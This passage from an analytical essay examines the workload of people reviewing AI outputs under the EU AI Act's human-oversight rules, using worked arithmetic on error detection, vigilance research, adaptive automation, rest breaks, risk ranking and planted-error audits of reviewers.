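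Bedard and colleagues come closest to separating the causes, because they asked the same workers about all of them. Workers who did a lot of oversight reported more effort and fatigue. Workers' ratings of their own productivity rose with up to three AI tools and fell with four or more. Switching between tools might explain the fall, though productivity is not a measure of strain. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* reports that people also felt more fatigued if they thought their company expected more output because of AI.

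These conditions probably occur together. A worker with a higher target may use more tools to reach it and then have more output to check. Bedard and colleagues attribute the strain to a combination of oversight and added workload, because people have to keep track of more results in the same amount of time. A statistical model could estimate how strongly each condition is associated with strain while holding the others constant, but it would need enough workers who faced one condition without the others. Even then, it could not show that the association was causal.

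Lee and colleagues' survey isolates checking better, because people rated the effort of evaluation within individual tasks. It suggests that checking alone usually does not make a task harder than it was without AI. The survey did not measure the effects of using several tools at once or working to a higher target, but it shows that pressure can change how people check. Forty-four participants mentioned lack of time as a reason not to think critically. One, a sales representative, had to meet a daily quota or risk losing their job, and had little time to consider what the AI produced.

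Higher targets may add strain by giving workers more outputs to check, but remove some of it by leading them to check each one less carefully. Two workers could report equal fatigue if one reviewed 20 documents properly and the other skimmed 60. The Berkeley researchers could see how such pressures reinforced each other, but not how much each contributed. The Danish survey counted new review tasks but didn't measure how tiring they were.

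Separating the causes matters because they call for different remedies. Bedard and colleagues recommend limiting the number of AI agents a person uses at once, which should help if the problem is switching between them. The limit would help much less if the person's work target had doubled, and could even make that target harder to reach.

An experiment could separate the effects of task, number of tools and target by varying them independently. Researchers would randomly assign office workers to write documents or check AI drafts, to use one tool or four, and to meet their usual target or a higher one, making eight groups. The effect of checking would be the difference in average strain between the four groups that check and the four that write. Both sets would have the same mix of tools and targets, so these could not explain the difference.

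The experiment would have to last for weeks, since the Berkeley employees felt the strain mainly when they looked back over a longer period. Researchers would also need to plant errors in the drafts and count how many the reviewers caught, because reviewers who had stopped reading might be the least tired.

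## Designing and regulating human review of AI outputs

Employers can usually decide how much AI output each person checks. They will soon have less choice in the European Union, because the AI Act requires that people can oversee any system it classes as high-risk. How much protection this gives depends on whether the overseers have enough time and attention to notice mistakes.

### What the AI Act requires

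The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Article 14 is mainly about the provider. Under the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

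- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Human oversight covers both monitoring and output review. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

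Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). Its third paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures (activeMind.legal, *Article 26*).

Neither article limits how many outputs a person may review or for how many hours. A provider could set a maximum number of outputs per reviewer in its instructions, which the deployer would then have to follow. But providers have little commercial reason to do this, since it would make their product more expensive to use. A regulator or court might also decide that "necessary support" includes enough time. Other EU and national laws still apply, including rules on working hours and breaks, but these rules limit time at work, not the number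 of outputs someone checks in an hour.

The Act does set a minimum number of reviewers for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a camera. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. Even for these systems, the Act does not specify how long each person should spend on the check.

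The provision on automation bias is unusual because it puts a psychological finding into law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that providers have to enable awareness of the bias. Awareness may not be enough, since many people in Parasuraman's 1993 experiment missed failures even though they had been warned that the system was unreliable.

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from the original general date of August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a product covered by EU safety law. Deployers therefore have more than a year to find out how much their reviewers can handle.

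### One reviewer and 600 outputs

Suppose an AI system assesses 600 applications a day and gets 2% of them, or 12, wrong. One reviewer has 420 minutes to check them. A full check takes 3 minutes, so the reviewer can check 140 assessments, less than a quarter of the total. The number of errors caught is:

Errors caught = errors × share that are in the outputs checked × share of those that the reviewer notices

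We assume that the reviewer notices 70% of errors in a full check and 35% in a 42-second look. The reviewer could choose the 140 assessments for full checks at random, or use a risk ranking that puts 60% of the errors among them. The reviewer could instead look at all 600 assessments for 42 seconds each.

| Method | Outputs checked | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check of a random sample | 140 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
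| Full check of the riskiest outputs | 140 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| 42-second glance at everything | 600 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Full check of everything | 600 | 12 | 8.4 |

The first three methods fit into one person's day, but each catches less than half of the errors. The fourth would take 30 hours, so the employer would need between four and five reviewers. If the outputs were face matches that two people had to verify separately, the work would take 60 hours and require nearly nine reviewers.

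The error rate affects how many errors each method catches but not which method is best. If 4% of the outputs were wrong, every figure in the last column would double. But the calculation assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors whether errors are common or rare. If their attention lapses when errors are rare, as vigilance research suggests, they would catch a smaller share of the errors made by a more accurate AI system.

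Whether to rank or glance depends on how good the ranking is. If the ranking puts half of the errors among the 140 outputs, the two methods catch the same number, since 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A useless ranking is no better than a random sample, which contains 23% of the errors. Glancing catches more errors than checking a random sample if it reveals more than about 16% of them, and more than using the 60% ranking if it reveals more than 42%. The assumed 35% is probably the least reliable figure here, because a glance may reveal nearly all the obvious errors and almost none that require looking something up.

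If a full check took 4 minutes instead of 3, the reviewer could do only 105 a day, and the random sample would catch 1.5 errors instead of 2. The number of errors caught in the ranked sample would fall by a smaller percentage, because the reviewer would drop its lowest-risk outputs.

The reviewer in this example also takes no breaks, never tires and spends no time correcting errors. If the share of errors the reviewer noticed fell from 70% to 50% halfway through the day, the random sample would catch 1.7 errors. If each correction took 8 minutes, correcting five errors would leave time for 13 fewer checks.

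The table also leaves out correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If reviewers rejected 5% of the correct outputs they saw, someone who glanced at everything would reject 29 correct assessments a day, compared with about seven for someone who fully checked a random sample. The table also counts all errors equally, although wrongly refusing someone a loan is worse than misspelling their name. Reviewers who prioritized outputs by likely harm might catch fewer errors but prevent more damage.

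### Breaking up the reviewer's day

An employer could try to improve detection by changing the reviewer's job, but most changes take time away from checking. For a random sample, the share of errors that the reviewer must notice to catch as many as before is:

Break-even share = 70% × 140 ÷ checks possible after the change

| Change | Checks a day | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| Do two assessments from scratch, at 15 minutes each | 130 | 75% |
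| Rest for 2 minutes after every 30 of checking | 131 | 75% |
| Rest for 5 minutes after every 30 of checking | 120 | 82% |
| Use a display that cuts each check to 2 minutes | 210 | 47% |

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) supports having people do some of the work by hand. Participants monitored an automated engine-status task for three half-hour sessions while they did tracking and fuel management by hand. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at detecting the automation's failures. One group then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had monitored badly did so. For the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout. The first two groups detected significantly more failures once the automation resumed.

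Ten minutes out of 90 is little time to spend on better monitoring, and selecting only the poor monitors reduces the total further. But no group spent the ten minutes resting, so the benefit may have come from the change of activity rather than from practice at the task. The task was also quite unlike reading assessments. In output review, the equivalent would be for the reviewer to decide a few cases before seeing the AI's answer. This might also help maintain the skill that Bainbridge expected operators to lose, but we don't know whether it would raise detection from 70% to 75%.

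Switching control between person and machine too often can raise workload. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, describe an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in which control alternated every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but had a higher workload. In a driving simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers controlled the car better when the automation handed back control at fixed intervals than when it did so because they had looked away from the road. Handing back control on a regular schedule may therefore be better than doing so unexpectedly.

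#### Automation that responds to workload

Another approach is to vary the amount of automation with the person's workload. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the person within a band of "proper" workload, since underload can be as dangerous as overload. Hilburn and colleagues tested this with air traffic controllers in 1997, switching on automated help based on the number of aircraft in the sector. *Adaptive Automation Based on Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2017) calls such results promising but points out that this kind of help arrives only after workload has risen.

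They tested earlier intervention with 18 aerospace students and staff who controlled simulated air traffic. If a person's instruction increased the number of aircraft pairs heading for conflict, the computer counted it as a bad decision. After one, two or three bad decisions, depending on the run, the computer spent 30 seconds suggesting new headings. It carried out each suggestion unless the person rejected it within 15 seconds. In a fourth run, people had no such help.

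Safety improved when help came after a single bad decision. The median number of alerts for aircraft about to get too close was zero, compared with two in each of the other runs. But neither workload rating changed significantly. People gave fewer heading instructions of their own, but their total number of actions did not fall because they also had to accept or reject suggestions. Offering help this readily also caused more frustration, mainly when a suggestion interfered with a plan the person had already worked out two or three steps ahead.

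IJtsma and colleagues conclude that frustration cancelled out a reduction in other parts of workload. That is possible, but neither overall rating changed significantly, so it is hard to be sure that the other parts fell. In addition, the participants were not professional controllers, and each run lasted only 15 minutes.

Letting the system approve more outputs by itself when the queue is long keeps the reviewer's workload steady, but it risks leaving a larger share of outputs unchecked by people at the busiest times. At the software company that doubled its developers' output, a growing share of code changes similarly received no human review. When the queue is long, it would be safer for the system to help the reviewer read faster or to call in a second reviewer.

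#### Rest and rotation

Rest has better experimental support, though the experiments used very short tasks. A reviewer who rested every half-hour for about two minutes, the length of break that helped Helton and Russell's participants, would lose only nine checks a day. A five-minute rest would be harder to justify on detection alone. A reviewer who notices 70% of errors without rests would have to notice 82% with them to catch as many errors in the remaining time, although one who averages only 55% without rests would need just 64%. Either rest should also make the day less tiring.

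Rotating people is easier in output review than in monitoring. A new reviewer can start with the next assessment, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators first had to get a feel for the running process. But rotation requires more trained people, or other work for them to do between review sessions. Switching to another task that demands close attention may not help, as it did not in Helton and Russell's experiment.

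### Choosing what to check and making it easier to see

Ranking outputs by risk improves detection the most in the calculation, and MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, supports the approach. But a radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, so the trial does not show that low-risk items can safely be left unread. The researchers could also count the cancers that screening had missed, whereas an employer may never learn of errors in assessments that nobody checked.

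Sometimes the language model that writes the outputs also ranks them for review by how likely they are to be wrong. If the model assigns a low probability of error to an output that is wrong, that output will rank near the bottom, where the reviewer won't see it. Using a separate system to rank the outputs might reduce this problem, though two systems can make the same mistake.

A reviewer can test the ranking by checking some low-risk outputs at random. In the example, the 460 outputs outside the top 140 contain 4.8 errors, or about one in 96. A reviewer who used 20 of the day's checks on this group would find an error about once every seven working days. At that rate, it would take months to tell whether the ranking was getting worse, so an employer should start the random checks early and keep the results.

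Risk ranking does not reduce workload if the reviewer still does 140 checks a day. An employer satisfied with the two errors that a random sample catches could catch as many with about 54 ranked checks, even if the errors were spread evenly among the top 140, and those checks would take less than three hours. More likely, the employer will keep the reviewer checking all day to catch more errors. The cases at the top of the ranking may also be harder to judge, so the same hours could be more tiring.

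A better display can help with any of these methods, and Cabrall and colleagues describe several examples from vehicles. Seppelt and Lee found benefits from a display that continuously showed how close adaptive cruise control was to its limits, based on the distance to the car in front and the closing speed. Pijnenburg tested a display without arbitrary icons for simulated partial driving automation, and it improved vigilance and reduced mental demand. In a threat-detection task in simulated flight, Gunn and colleagues obtained lower workload with cues and with an immediate, meaningful response to each detection, shooting down the target.

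For written outputs, a display could show each claim next to the document it came from, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for the source. Article 14 already refers to tools for interpreting a system's output. If such a display cut a full check from 3 minutes to 2 and the reviewer still noticed 70% of errors, the random sample would catch 2.9 errors instead of 2. It would catch as many errors as before even if the reviewer noticed only 47%.

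A display that guides reviewers costs money to build, and they may look only where it directs them. Linking every claim to a source, for example, doesn't show what the output left out. Cues can also make people work harder, as the sound alerts may have done in the experiment with the simulated unmanned vehicle. An employer who wanted to improve detection and lighten the workload would need to measure both.

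### Avoiding the supervisory role

These designs all assume that someone has to supervise the machine. To find other ways researchers had tried to solve the problem of attention, Cabrall and colleagues sorted recommendations from 34 publications into six approaches. Three raters independently chose the best-fitting approach for each publication and could add others in order of fit. A first choice counted for one point and a second choice for half a point.

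| Approach | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervisory role | Do not sell partial driving automation | 3 |
| Reduce the role | Hand control back at intervals | 33.5 |
| Change how the role feels | Make the car seem less capable than it is | 5.5 |
| Train, select or reward people | Give points for good driving | 23.5 |
| Support people's thinking | Show clearly what the automation is doing | 34 |
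| Make use of the surroundings | Show the automation's limits in relation to traffic | 32 |

The points reflect what researchers recommend, not what works. The raters often disagreed. All three made the same first choice for only six publications, though this was more than chance would produce. Avoiding the role came last, but the method made this likely. The searches were for work on "keeping attention in supervisory control" and "keeping engagement in supervisory control", which would tend to find authors who accept that people will supervise.

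The argument for avoiding the supervisory role is stronger than its score suggests. Banks and colleagues watched videos of people using Tesla's Autopilot on the road and saw signs of complacency and excessive trust. They concluded that a person should either drive or not drive, and that carmakers need not offer a supervisory role just because the technology allows it.

One way to avoid making people monitors of AI is to have a person do the work and the machine check it. The "safety net" in German breast screening worked this way. The person stays involved and never has to search a machine's mostly correct work for errors. But the person still does the whole task, so the employer saves no labour.

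Another option is to let the machine work alone where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, and have people do the rest. Apart from its rule on biometric identification, Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every output. Overseers of a high-risk system must still be able to understand, override and stop it, but they might do this by tracking its error rate and investigating unusual results. It is unclear how far regulators will accept this for decisions about jobs or loans, because the Act requires oversight to be proportionate but does not define what that means for each use.

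### Whether a reviewer who misses most errors is worth having

The reviewer in the example who checks a random sample misses ten of 12 errors, but may still be worth paying for if some errors are very costly. Suppose one error in a hundred is severe. The system then makes a severe error about once every eight working days, and the reviewer catches one about every 51 days. If the reviewer costs €300 a day, the review pays for itself if each severe error caught prevents more than about €15,000 of harm, not counting the benefit of catching ordinary errors.

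Reviewers can also help people who think the system has wrongly decided their case, by looking at it again and reversing the decision if necessary. Appeals can direct attention to errors because applicants know things about their own cases that a reviewer can't learn from a random sample. If 30 people appealed each day and four of the errors were among their cases, the reviewer would have 14 minutes for each appeal and, at a detection rate of 90%, would catch 3.6 errors, more than by checking at random. But people can't appeal against a mistake they don't know about, and few will complain about one in their favour.

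Accountability is another reason to keep a reviewer. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority, which should mean that they can stop a faulty system without first persuading the people who bought it. They can use that authority only if they learn that the system is faulty. A reviewer who has 42 seconds for each output may be blamed for errors that nobody could have found in that time.

Critics object that human review can exist in name only. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Act relies on oversight without evidence that it works. That is too sweeping if applied to all human review, since one reviewer per scan worked well in MASAI. But there are grounds for concern, because people let most of the planted problems through in both the 2025 experiment on AI-drafted replies to patients and the 2026 experiment on approving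 a coding agent's commands.

Review in name only can be worse than no review if it makes others less careful. A manager might release a system because a person checks its decisions, and an applicant might not appeal for the same reason. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of human oversight. A chart doesn't show whether the person responsible has time to check the system's decisions.

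A regulator could start with simple arithmetic:

Time available per output = minutes assigned to review ÷ outputs assigned

An employer who gives one person 420 minutes to review 600 outputs allows an average of 42 seconds for each. If the written procedure requires a careful check that takes 3 minutes, the reviewer cannot follow it for every output. Calculating the time available per output can reveal an impossible workload, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer who has enough time uses it well.

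To test that, the employer could plant known errors among the outputs and count how many the reviewer finds. Checking 50 planted errors would take two and a half hours, spread over several weeks. If the reviewer found 35 of them, the detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 83%. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones, including omissions, and the employer would have to remove them before anyone acted on them. The employer could also compare detection rates early and late in the day to see whether the reviewer's attention declines, and ask for workload ratings at the same times to see whether the reviewer notices the decline.
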